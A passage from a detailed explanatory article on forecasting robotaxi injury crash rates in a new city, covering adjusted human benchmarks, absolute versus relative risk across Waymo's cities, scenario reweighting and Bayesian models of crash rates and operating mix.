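With the planned shares, the weighted rate is 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.4 per million miles, 1.42 times the county's overall rate. Human drivers would have this rate if they spread their miles over the map as the fleet does, assuming the risk in each cell stayed the same.

Real cells are much smaller, about 1.27 square kilometers each. Chen and colleagues would have preferred even smaller cells, but police reports often give imprecise crash locations. Overly large cells average safe and dangerous streets together, which moves the result back toward the county's overall rate.

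For injury crashes, the adjustment multiplied the human rate by 1.38 in San Francisco, 1.34 in Los Angeles and 1.19 in Phoenix. When Waymo adopted the method in October 2024, its combined any-injury benchmark rose from 2.97 to 3.84. The multiplier must be calculated separately for each outcome. For serious injuries in Los Angeles it was 0.99, so accounting for Waymo's driving more in busier areas barely changed that benchmark.

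Chen and colleagues used miles that Waymo had already driven, but in a new city the fleet's miles are only planned, and the plan may change. If the operator in the example opens with 80% of its miles in the suburbs and 20% in the outskirts, the benchmark is 1.8. When the operator expands downtown, the benchmark rises to 3.4, even though local people drive just as they did before.

Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in and around the Sunset, a neighborhood with fewer crashes than average, so the multiplier on the city's human crash rate was below 1. It rose above 1 as the service spread to the northeast of the city. San Francisco's overall human rate would therefore have been too lenient a benchmark at the start, and a Sunset benchmark would have been too strict after the expansion.

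### Time of day, weather and the choice of driver

Federal traffic data give only annual averages, which used to rule out adjusting for time of day in most cities. For San Francisco, Chen and colleagues found a 2016 county estimate of driving by time of day. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the injury benchmark by 5% and the airbag benchmark by 16%.

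Hourly traffic volumes from the data company Inrix have since made the adjustment possible elsewhere. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined these volumes with crash records from the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Waymo's injury crash rate over 127 million miles was 82% below that higher benchmark.

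Waymo's five-city table still adjusts only for location, so its benchmarks are probably somewhat low for a fleet that operates late at night. In a new city with hourly traffic data, the analyst can split each grid cell into day and night and ask the operator for its planned hours as well as its planned areas.

Adjusting the benchmark for weather is harder. Police record the weather at a crash, but nobody records how many miles people drive in heavy fog or snow, so analysts can't calculate crash rates per mile for those conditions. They also can't easily calculate a benchmark for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Public data are too limited to give crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The usual benchmark therefore covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or driving a 20-year-old car.

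The average local driver is a fair baseline for asking what happens when robotaxis replace average driving. Someone who would otherwise take a taxi with a careful driver may want a stricter baseline. The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter little to the comparison. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 86% fewer than recent human-driven models.

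### Agreed rules for a fair comparison

Tesla's published crash rates for Autopilot, a driver assistance system that a person must supervise, looked much better than those for manual driving. But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and driver age, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared. He had no detailed mileage from Tesla, so he estimated the mix of roads from other driving studies. An analyst in a new city similarly lacks detailed mileage until the fleet has driven there, and has to estimate the mix of roads from other sources.

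*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) turned such lessons into fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). The group behind it included people from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. The first recommendation is to make sure the crashes and miles in both records are comparable, including the places, roads and driving conditions. Where some bias is likely to remain, researchers should show how the result changes under other assumptions, or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look worse.

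Under the checklist, researchers should also state their uncertainty, describe the deployment precisely, and explain their methods clearly enough for someone with the same data to repeat the study. The checklist warns against assuming that a fleet with few minor crashes will have few serious ones.

The first recommendation takes some thought because even a seemingly objective measure, such as the number of vehicles towed, can mislead. A robotaxi may need a tow after a light knock that damages a sensor, while a person would drive home after the same knock. Comparing tow-aways would therefore make the robotaxi look worse for reasons that have little to do with how it drives.

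The checklist is for studies of past driving. A forecast for a new city needs the same care with the data, plus an assumption about what doesn't change when a fleet moves there.

### Absolute rate or relative risk

A fleet's absolute crash rate might stay the same in a new city, so that a service with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere would have about 0.67 there. Alternatively, its relative risk, which is its crash rate divided by the human benchmark, might stay the same, so that a fleet with 82% fewer crashes than human drivers elsewhere would also have 82% fewer than human drivers in the new city.

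Data from Waymo's five cities allow a rough test, but Waymo has not published one. The calculations here use its rounded any-injury crash rates through June 2026 and infer crash counts from those rates and the miles driven.

Waymo's injury crash rate in Atlanta can be predicted from pooled data for the other four cities. Waymo had 176 injury crashes in those four cities over 262.7 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers at the benchmark rates would have had 968 over the same distance, so Waymo's pooled relative risk is 176/968, or 0.18. Multiplying that by Atlanta's human rate of 6.44 gives 1.17 crashes per million miles, almost twice the forecast of 0.67 from Waymo's pooled crash rate alone.

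Both forecasts fall inside the interval of 0.33 to 1.67 around Waymo's observed rate of 0.81. Over Waymo's miles in Atlanta, the forecasts predict 5.8 and 10.1 crashes. The actual count was seven, which is only about 1.5 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, so the Atlanta data alone can't show which forecast is more accurate.

The other cities have more crashes. The last two columns of the next table give the number of crashes each method would predict for each city using data from the other four.

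| City | Waymo rate | Human rate | Relative risk | Waymo crashes | Predicted from absolute rate | Predicted from relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.29 | 52 | 67 | 28 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.10 | 55 | 56 | 150 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.35 | 58 | 41 | 24 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.16 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.13 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

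The absolute rate predicts better in every city except Austin, where both methods come close. In San Francisco it is almost exactly right, while the relative risk predicts nearly three times as many crashes as occurred. Waymo's highest crash rate is 1.7 times its lowest, but its highest relative risk is 3.5 times its lowest. If the five cities shared one crash rate, chance would produce a spread in rates at least this wide about one time in five, but chance would practically never produce such a wide spread in relative risk if they shared one relative risk.

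The relative risk also depends on how the analyst weights the cities. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 968 expected human crashes, so it has the most influence on the pooled figure of 0.18. Weighting the four cities equally raises that figure to 0.22 and the Atlanta forecast to 1.44, but lowers the absolute forecast only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65.

Airbag crashes provide a second test, which doesn't use the 32% correction. Waymo's rates range from 0.23 to 0.32 per million miles, and its relative risks from 0.08 to 0.23. For Atlanta, the absolute rate predicts 2.6 crashes and the relative risk predicts 4.5. Waymo had two. This supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker because there were about 80 airbag crashes in all five cities.

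### Why either might carry over

A fleet's absolute crash rate could stay the same in a new city because the same software drives everywhere. The software doesn't drink or text, and it is supposed to keep to the speed limit. If drinking, texting and speeding explain much of the difference in crash rates between one city's drivers and another's, there is no reason to expect the same difference in the fleet's rate.

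But robotaxis share the road with human drivers, and nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. A city with more tailgaters, more people running red lights or worse junctions should be more dangerous for every car, so the fleet's crash rate should rise at least partly with the human rate. The table shows surprisingly little sign of this.

One possible reason is that the human rates don't measure danger consistently across cities. Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.5 injury crashes for every airbag crash, compared with 1.4 in Austin. San Francisco's crashes may happen at lower speeds and involve more pedestrians, or its police may record more minor injuries. If the difference is in police recording, San Francisco's human rate would be higher without its streets being more dangerous, and there would be no reason to expect Waymo's rate to be higher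 there too.

In the study by Teoh and colleagues, which used police-reportable crashes, San Francisco had the lowest human crash rate of the four cities, but in Waymo's injury table it has the highest. Waymo's relative risk in San Francisco was 0.65 in Teoh's study and is 0.10 in Waymo's table. The outcomes, areas and years all differ, but a relative risk that can vary this much is unreliable for predicting risk in a new city unless the analyst builds every benchmark in the same way.

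An error in the estimated share of injury crashes that go unreported doesn't affect the forecast if it is the same in every city. If the true share were 20% everywhere instead of 32%, each city's relative risk would rise and the new city's human rate would fall by the same factor, so their product would not change. Differences in reporting between cities do cause errors in the forecast.

There is also a middle course, which lets the fleet's rate follow the human rate partway:

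new rate = pooled fleet rate × (local human rate / pooled human rate)^b

Setting b to 0 carries over the absolute rate, and setting it to 1 carries over the relative risk. Fitting the formula to the five injury rates gives b close to 0, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a city where human drivers crash twice as often would have a fleet rate only 23% higher. The interval is valid only if the cities differ in no other way that matters, so the real uncertainty is wider. All five are also large, mostly warm cities that Waymo chose.

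The absolute rate is therefore the better starting point for Waymo, though five cities are very few. A regulator can guard against a wrong choice by calculating both forecasts. The absolute rate gives the higher forecast where the human benchmark is below 3.77, the average across Waymo's cities, and the relative risk gives the higher one where the benchmark is above it. With a human rate of 2, the forecast is 0.67 using the absolute rate and 0.36 using the relative risk. With a human rate of 8, the forecasts are 0.67 and 1.43.

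### Benchmarks made by the operator

Waymo employees developed most of the methods described here, and a higher human benchmark makes Waymo look better. The two main adjustments together nearly double the benchmark. Correcting for unreported injuries multiplies it by 1.47, and reweighting by location multiplied it by another 1.29 in 2024.

Removing both adjustments would lower the benchmark to about 2.0 per million miles, if the 2024 multiplier still holds. Waymo's rate would then be 66% below the benchmark instead of 82%. In Los Angeles, with that city's own multiplier, the advantage would shrink to about a third. There are good reasons for both adjustments, so the lower figures aren't more accurate, but they show how much of the claimed advantage depends on Waymo's choices. Waymo would still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers without the adjustments.

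Outsiders can check much of this because Waymo publishes the identifiers of the crashes it counts, along with human crashes, human miles and its own miles for each map cell. Waymo thanked two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for prompting some of the changes in its October 2024 release, which raised both its own injury count and the human benchmark. Waymo's crash rate was also far below a separate benchmark built by Teoh and colleagues, even though that benchmark doesn't correct for unreported crashes.

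The files Waymo released in September 2025 compared its driving up to that summer with human crashes from 2022, although human crash rates change over time. The methodology on Waymo's results page describes the human data for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, but not for Atlanta, where the benchmark is about twice Austin's. Someone outside the company should rebuild Atlanta's benchmark from Georgia's records, because Atlanta is the newest city in the table and the natural test case for a forecast.

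In a new city, a state agency or university could calculate the benchmark before launch and publish the rule for updating it as the service area grows. The agency or university would still need the operator's miles by cell and hour, which a regulator could require as a permit condition.

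## Dividing driving into scenarios and reweighting them

A single crash rate from old cities applies to a new one if the fleet will meet the same situations there in the same proportions. The five large, mostly warm cities in Waymo's record may roughly meet this condition, but another city could have more rain, more night trips or narrower streets. The cars will already have driven through nearly every kind of situation found there, so the new city will differ mainly in how often each one comes up.

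An analyst can therefore sort past driving into scenarios, estimate the fleet's crash rate in each, and add the rates up in the new city's proportions:

new city's rate = Σ (wₛ × λₛ)

Here wₛ is the share of the new city's miles in scenario s, and λₛ is the fleet's crash rate in that scenario. The shares add up to one and make up the operating mix. The calculation resembles the dynamic benchmark for human drivers, but it uses the fleet's crash rates instead of human ones and scenarios instead of map cells. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to software testing, where engineers divide a program's possible inputs into groups and weight each group's failure rate by how often users will supply those inputs.

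The formula suits conditions that last, such as rain or darkness. A left turn across traffic is an event, so it makes more sense to count turns than miles. For a lasting condition, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) multiplies the share of driving time by the rate of dangerous behavior during that time. For an event, it multiplies the number of encounters by the probability of dangerous behavior in each. For example, if a car makes one such turn every two miles and crashes in one of every two million turns, left turns add 0.25 crashes per million miles. An analyst can use both kinds of scenario in one forecast, as long as a crash during a left turn in the rain counts only once.

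### A fleet with easy and hard miles

Suppose a fleet has driven 20 million miles in its existing cities, 18 million of them easy and 2 million hard. It now plans to enter a city where 40% of its miles will be hard.

| | Easy miles | Hard miles | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million miles driven so far | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Injury crashes | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.39 | 3.0 | 0.65 |
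| Share of miles in the old cities | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of miles in the new city | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Contribution to the new city's rate | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.43 |

The forecast is about 1.4 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the fleet's overall rate of 0.65, even though the cars drive as well as before in every situation.

The forecast is also much less certain than the fleet's 20 million miles would suggest. Six crashes in 2 million hard miles give an exact 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5 crashes per million miles. Over that interval, with the easy rate held at 0.39, the forecast ranges from about 0.7 to 2.8. Seven crashes in 18 million easy miles give an interval of 0.16 to 0.80 for the easy rate, but varying that rate alone moves the forecast only between 1.3 and 1.7.

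Using the overall rate would give a much narrower interval, 0.35 to 1.11, because it draws on all 13 crashes. The forecast of 1.43 lies outside that interval. The interval describes the old cities' mix of miles, so its precision doesn't make it more accurate for a city with a different mix.

The approximate variance of the forecast shows where more data would help:

variance ≈ Σ (wₛ² × kₛ / mₛ²)

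where kₛ is the number of crashes in scenario s and mₛ the million miles driven in it. The hard miles contribute 0.24 and the easy miles 0.008, which gives a standard error of 0.50. Another million hard miles with crashes at the same rate would reduce that to 0.41. Another million easy miles would leave it at 0.50.

The operating mix is also uncertain because the new service doesn't exist yet. If the hard share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the forecast ranges from 1.2 to 1.7, before accounting for uncertainty in the crash rates. In this example, the sparse crash data adds more uncertainty than the mix does, but the mix could add more for a fleet that has driven more hard miles.

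### How finely to divide

The hard miles are themselves a mixture of scenarios. Suppose there are four, with half a million miles each, in which the fleet had three, two, one and no crashes respectively. The second-to-last column shows the forecast for the new city if all its hard miles came from a single scenario.

| Hard scenario | Crashes | Rate per million miles | Forecast if all hard miles are of this kind | Same forecast after partial pooling |
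|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown at night | 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Heavy rain | 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Roadworks | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Streets with trams | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A single "hard" group gives a forecast of 1.4 for all four cities. If the differences are real, that is far too low for a city of late-night downtown trips. Using four groups gives each city its own forecast, but with almost no data to support it. The forecast of 0.2 for the city with trams assumes that driving near trams carries no crash risk, but by the rule of three, half a million miles without a crash is compatible with a rate of up to 6 per million miles.

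Real catalogues are much finer than this, and one from NHTSA has 37 situations that lead to crashes. According to *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026), four broad kinds of conflict (rear-end, crossing-path, lane-change and leaving the road) account for about 81% of the police-reported crashes in which a light vehicle made the critical move. Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would average about five for each of the 37 situations, and the seven in Atlanta would leave at least 30 situations with no crashes.

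Dividing driving into more categories should make the driving within each category more alike. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tested this by having a neural network sort three-second recordings of German highway traffic into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The recordings within a category did become more alike as the number of categories grew. But the network got no better at predicting whether a car was about to change lanes, and was right about 87% of the time with each number of categories. They concluded that there is not yet a reliable way to find the best number.

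Dividing driving into groups is useful for a crash forecast if the fleet's crash rate differs between the groups and the new city contains them in different proportions from the old cities. For example, separating wet roads from dry ones doesn't help if it rains equally often in the new city and the old ones. A division that fails either condition barely changes the forecast and adds noise.

### Borrowing between similar scenarios

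Partial pooling lets an analyst keep the fine groups by moving each scenario's rate toward the average for similar ones. With a credibility weight of 0.4, the four hard rates of 6, 4, 2 and 0 become 4.2, 3.4, 2.6 and 1.8. The forecasts in the last column of the table then range from 1.0 to 1.9, compared with 0.2 to 2.6 without pooling.

The weight of 0.4 is invented, and six crashes are too few to estimate a better one. If all four scenarios were equally dangerous, chance would still spread six crashes at least this unevenly about half the time. The data are therefore compatible with a weight of zero, which would treat the four scenarios as one group, but also with large differences between them. The formula that sets such weights for cities also works for scenarios, but it needs more crashes than this. Until more crashes are recorded, the weight has to be based on judgment about how much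 hard scenarios tend to differ.

Partial pooling also assumes that the scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the crash data, the analyst has no reason to expect any scenario to be more dangerous than another. That assumption is doubtful if engineers already know that the sensors work worse in heavy rain. Pooling would then pull the rain estimate down toward the average, making the forecast too low in the rainiest cities.

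An analyst can reduce the problem by modeling known differences first and pooling only what remains. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* does this for cities, treating them as exchangeable only after adjusting for the mix of road types, intersection density, the share of intersections with signals, hours of rain or fog, and time of day. The same approach would work for scenarios, with speed or visibility as the measured features, although each feature adds another number to estimate from the same few crashes.

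### Popov's model with a rate for each condition

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) contains the most detailed argument for separate rates. Popov, a reliability researcher who also worked on the paper by Zhao and colleagues, criticizes Bayesian models that use a single crash rate for all driving. Popov calls these black-box models because they use only the total miles and crashes and ignore where the miles were driven.

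Pooling all test miles counts a mile on a quiet motorway as much as a mile in a crowded city center. A developer could drive for months in easy conditions without a crash, and the predicted crash rate would fall for every condition, including those the cars had hardly driven in. The usual defense is that the test miles are typical of future driving. Popov considers this a strong assumption that is hard to justify and harder to enforce, especially early in a deployment. For example, Waymo's first driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in and around the relatively safe Sunset neighborhood, and its later driving was different.

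Popov's alternative splits the operational design domain into separate operating conditions and describes two kinds of uncertainty. The first is uncertainty about the crash probability per mile in each condition, which it models with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b has a mean of a/(a + b) and behaves roughly like a record of a crashes in a + b miles. After N more miles with r crashes in that condition, the parameters become a + r and b + N − r.

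The second is the operating mix, which Popov models with a Dirichlet distribution. This extends the Beta distribution to several shares that must add up to one. Its parameters act like miles already counted in each condition. With parameters of 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, the expected shares are 10%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Each mile driven in a condition adds one to that condition's parameter, whether or not a crash occurs.

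The model multiplies each condition's share by its crash probability and adds up the results to get the overall crash rate, as in the reweighting formula. Because the shares and probabilities are uncertain, the overall rate is a distribution, which Popov calculates numerically. The mean is easier to calculate because it is the sum of each condition's expected share times its expected crash probability.

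Popov found no public data detailed enough to fit the model, so all the examples use invented numbers. In the first, the share of miles driven in each of five conditions is known exactly. The worst condition makes up 10% of the miles and the safest 40%, which gives an average of 2.3 crashes per 1,000 miles. Swapping those two shares raises the average to 3.9, and dividing the miles equally among the five conditions gives 3.0.

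### How crash-free driving can raise the estimate

In the second example, the mix is uncertain, and five cars each drive 100 miles without a crash. The table gives the mean of each parameter, with crash rates per 1,000 miles.

| Condition | Crash rate before | Share before | New crash-free miles | Crash rate after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 10% | 127 | 4.7 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10% | 123 | 2.2 | 22.2% |
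| 3 | 1.3 | 40% | 109 | 1.2 | 24.8% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 30% | 76 | 1.9 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10% | 65 | 2.1 | 12.5% |
| Overall | 2.29 | | 500 | 2.45 | |

The estimated crash rate fell in every condition, but the overall estimate rose from 2.29 to 2.45 because the cars drove a quarter of their miles in condition 1, the most dangerous, rather than the tenth assumed in the prior. With the assumed mix, the crash-free miles would have lowered the overall estimate to 1.95. Updating the mix but not the crash rates would have raised it to 3.07.

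A single-rate model that starts from the same overall prior uses only the favorable evidence. It raises the probability that the true rate is below 2 per 1,000 miles from 41% to 56%, while the model with five conditions lowers it to 36%. For a threshold of 3 per 1,000 miles, the single-rate model raises the probability from 82% to 91%, while the five-condition model lowers it to 76%. Popov makes the same criticism of conservative Bayesian inference, a method for choosing cautious priors, because it also uses a single rate.

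A second version of the example has the same miles but two crashes, one in condition 1 and one in condition 2. Popov appears to be mistaken in reporting that the single-rate model is still more optimistic than the prior. Two crashes in 500 miles is a rate of 4 per 1,000, well above the prior average, so any sensible update should raise the estimate. The paper also prints the same single-rate probabilities with and without the crashes. Recalculating from the paper's parameters gives averages of about 2.5 with a single rate and 3.2 with five. Both are higher than the prior average, though the single-rate model is still the more optimistic.

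The crash-free result is correct, but it depends heavily on Popov's weak prior on the mix. The Dirichlet parameters add up to 100, so 500 new miles outweigh them five to one. If maps and traffic counts had provided as much evidence as 100,000 miles of driving, the same drive would hardly have changed the mix, and the overall rate would have fallen to about 1.95.

The result also requires the 500 miles to be a fair sample of future driving. Test drivers often seek out difficult roads, so their routes are a poor guide to where paying passengers will go. An analyst should use such miles to update the crash rates but not the mix of scenarios. Consecutive miles are also alike, since a car in heavy rain will probably still be in it a mile later, so 500 miles contain less information about the mix than 500 independent samples would. Popov suggests that a model of how a car moves from one condition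 to the next might handle this better.

The crash rates in the example are thousands of times higher than Waymo's injury rate. At realistic rates, 500 crash-free miles would provide almost no information about crash risk, but as much information about the mix of scenarios as in the example. With the same prior on the mix, the predicted rate would then rise by about a third. For a fleet in its first weeks in a city, the earliest useful information will probably be about where and when the cars drive.

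### Independent conditions and shared faults

Popov's model assumes that the crash rates in the five conditions are independent, so miles driven in one condition don't affect the estimates for the others. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is hard to believe when all the cars run the same software. A fault in recognizing cyclists could cause crashes at night, in rain and on clear afternoons. A good record in one condition should therefore lower the estimated crash rates for the others a little, and a crash in one should raise them.

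Popov acknowledges this and suggests relaxing the assumption with copulas, functions that link separate distributions so that high values of one tend to go with high values of another. Popov does not specify how to choose the strength of the link. With a positive link, the 373 crash-free miles in conditions 2 to 5 would also have lowered the estimated rate in condition 1, bringing the overall estimate below 2.45.

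This is another way to do partial pooling. A hierarchical model links the conditions automatically because their rates all come from a common distribution. Popov describes the single-rate model as an extreme form of dependence, in which every mile counts equally as evidence about all conditions. The independent model is at the other extreme. Partial pooling covers the range between them, and the right point depends on how many faults the conditions share.

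The most useful part of Popov's proposal for a new city may be the record-keeping. An operator that logs miles and crashes by condition can replace the old city's mix of conditions with the new city's, see which conditions have too little evidence, and concentrate further testing on those. An operator that records only totals may have to start the assessment again in every city.

### Evidence that crash types differ

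Reweighting scenarios matters only if a fleet's crash rate differs between them, and Waymo's record suggests large differences. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026 with the number it calculates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
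| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Airbag crashes follow the same pattern, with reductions of 95% for intersection crashes and 41% for front-to-rear crashes. In both tables, human drivers have a higher rate of intersection crashes than front-to-rear crashes, but Waymo has far more front-to-rear crashes.

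The mix of crash types could matter a good deal in a new city. Suppose human drivers in two cities have 4 injury crashes per million miles. In the first city, half of these crashes are between vehicles at intersections and a tenth are front-to-rear. In the second, a fifth are at intersections and two fifths are front-to-rear. Applying Waymo's relative risk for each type gives forecasts of about 0.6 crashes per million miles in the first city and 1.1 in the second. Such differences might explain part of why Waymo's relative risk varies so much between its five cities. Researchers could check this using the crash-type figures for each city, which Waymo offers as a download.

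Crash types only approximate scenarios, because they describe what happened in a crash, while estimating λₛ requires the number of miles or encounters in which such a crash could have happened. Waymo's table doesn't include how many intersections the cars crossed or how often they stopped with someone behind them. The forecast for the two cities therefore depends on relative risk carrying over for each crash type, although overall relative risk did not carry over well.

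*Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers a wider set of companies and compares the mix of crash types in federal reports with that of human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. Both differences held under every definition of a reportable crash used in the paper. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

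These results agree with Waymo's table but are not independent of it, because Waymo vehicles account for 79% of the driverless crashes under the wider definition and nearly all under the stricter one. A language model assigned the crash types from written accounts and agreed with the structured data in 74% of the cases that could be checked. The paper also shows that narrow crash categories can easily mislead. Backing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars when a tow of either vehicle made a crash serious enough to count. None remained when only a tow of the other vehicle counted, because only the driverless car had been towed in each of them.

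Conditions may matter as much as maneuvers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. They found that crashes were 5.25 times as likely for the automated group as for the human group at dawn or dusk, and about twice as likely during turns. The second finding seems to contradict the low share of turn-across-path crashes, but the study included cars with a human driver, counted all kinds of turns and addressed a different question. An operator with detailed logs could resolve this by dividing its crashes during turns by the number of turns its vehicles made.

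### The same scenario at different severities

A city's mix of scenarios affects how severe its crashes are as well as how many there are. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds crash consequences, such as the severity of injuries, to the formula as a third factor. For each scenario, it multiplies exposure by the probability of a crash and by these consequences, then adds up the results over the whole operational design domain.

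The third factor can change the ranking of the scenarios. In *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) examined one scenario, turns at intersections, in several US datasets. It accounted for 27.3% of the vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes but only 13.3% of those in fatal ones. An analyst who took the weights from non-fatal crashes would overstate how much turns contribute to deaths.

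Severity can also depend on the neighborhood. Jiao, Baik and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment*, studied 496 crashes of autonomous vehicles in San Francisco. The crashes clustered downtown, but those in residential areas tended to be more severe. A service that moved from downtown to the suburbs might therefore have fewer but more severe crashes. The evidence is weak for driverless cars because the automated system was not engaged in 44% of the crashes. Jiao and colleagues also warn that a model fitted in one place may predict poorly in another.

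### Estimating the operating mix

The rates in the formula come from the fleet's past driving, but the shares have to come from the new city. Much of the information is public, so an analyst could assemble it before the first car arrives. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes seven cities using 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 meters across. OpenStreetMap, a free online map, supplies the length of each class of road, the number of intersections and the proportion with signals. Census surveys supply population density and how people commute.

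Such data describe the city's streets, but the formula requires the miles the fleet will drive. Waymo notes that a ride-hailing service's driving mix depends largely on what its passengers want. To estimate that mix, an analyst can use local taxi or ride-hailing records to sample likely trips within the planned service area and hours, then route each trip over the map. Adding up the routes gives the miles driven on each class of road and the number of intersections of each kind crossed. The estimate must also include driving without passengers, which can be a large part of the total.

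Traffic counts then show how busy those roads are at the relevant hours, and weather records give the hours of rain, fog or snow. Simply multiplying the shares of miles driven in two conditions can give the wrong share for the combination. If 40% of the miles are at night and 10% are in rain, rainy nights make up 4% of the miles only if rain is equally common by day and by night, and if people don't order more rides when it rains, which they probably do.

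Maps don't show double-parked vans, faded lane markings or how local drivers behave at a four-way stop, so someone has to drive the area to observe them. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes the usual procedure, in which people drive the area manually, tag the camera and laser sensor recordings, and break them down into scenarios. Waymo sends a small fleet to an unfamiliar region, with human specialists driving at first (Waymo, 2023). These miles provide evidence about the mix of scenarios but none about the system's crash rate, because a person is driving.

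A car that maps every street once samples the city by street length, which overrepresents quiet streets. Suppose the hard streets in the invented city make up 15% of the street length but will carry 40% of the fleet's miles. A forecast based on the mapping drive would be 0.78 crashes per million miles, when it should be 1.43. The analyst can correct this by reweighting the recordings to match the planned trips.

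Counting events in the recordings is also difficult. Ali and colleagues used an algorithm to find turns in recordings of 34.5 million miles of ordinary driving by more than 3,500 volunteers in six US locations. It found about 2.1 million, or one every 16 miles. That seems low for everyday driving, so the algorithm probably missed or excluded many turns. Dividing crashes by an undercount of turns makes the crash rate per turn too high. The error cancels out only if the analyst counts turns in the new city with the same algorithm and it misses the same proportion there.

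The mix of scenarios will also change after launch. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and an operator will add neighborhoods and operating hours. Publishing a forecast for each planned stage of the service is therefore better than publishing one figure for the city.

### Situations the fleet has never met

Some of the new city's driving may not fit any existing scenario. A statistical test can indicate how common such driving might be. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 independent samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a situation that makes up 0.1% of driving.

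Roßberg and colleagues estimated how many recordings it would take to see every category in a catalogue at least once, including a hypothetical extra category that occurs once in a thousand recordings. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem. They would need about 3,900 recordings for 64 categories, 30,000 for 128 and 35,800 for 253, because finer catalogues contain more rare categories. By this test, the roughly 14,000 recordings they had were enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128. The figures are approximate because the full calculation was too large to run. The researchers had also selected the recordings to contain roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and cars staying in lane, which distorts how common each category is.

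Zhao and colleagues point out that testing every category in a catalogue at least once shows how much of the catalogue the tests covered, but leaves the remaining crash risk unknown. They cite an old study of IBM software in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Finding and fixing many such faults can fill in a catalogue while hardly changing how often the system fails.

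The test also applies only to the place where the samples were collected. Waymo's 271 million miles include almost no snow, which is good evidence that snow is rare in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but not that it is rare in Minneapolis. In a snowy city, weather records can provide the share wₛ, but the fleet has almost no miles or crashes in snow from which to estimate λₛ.

The analyst can still calculate how much the missing rate matters. Suppose 2% of the miles in the invented city will be in snow, and the other 98% contribute 1.40 crashes per million miles. If snow is as dangerous as the other hard miles, the total is 1.46, and if it is ten times as dangerous, the total is 2.0. Leaving snow out of the sum would assume its crash rate is zero. Pooling snow with other bad-weather scenarios gives a starting value, but it assumes that their crash rates are similar, and slush on a sensor may cause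 failures that rain does not.

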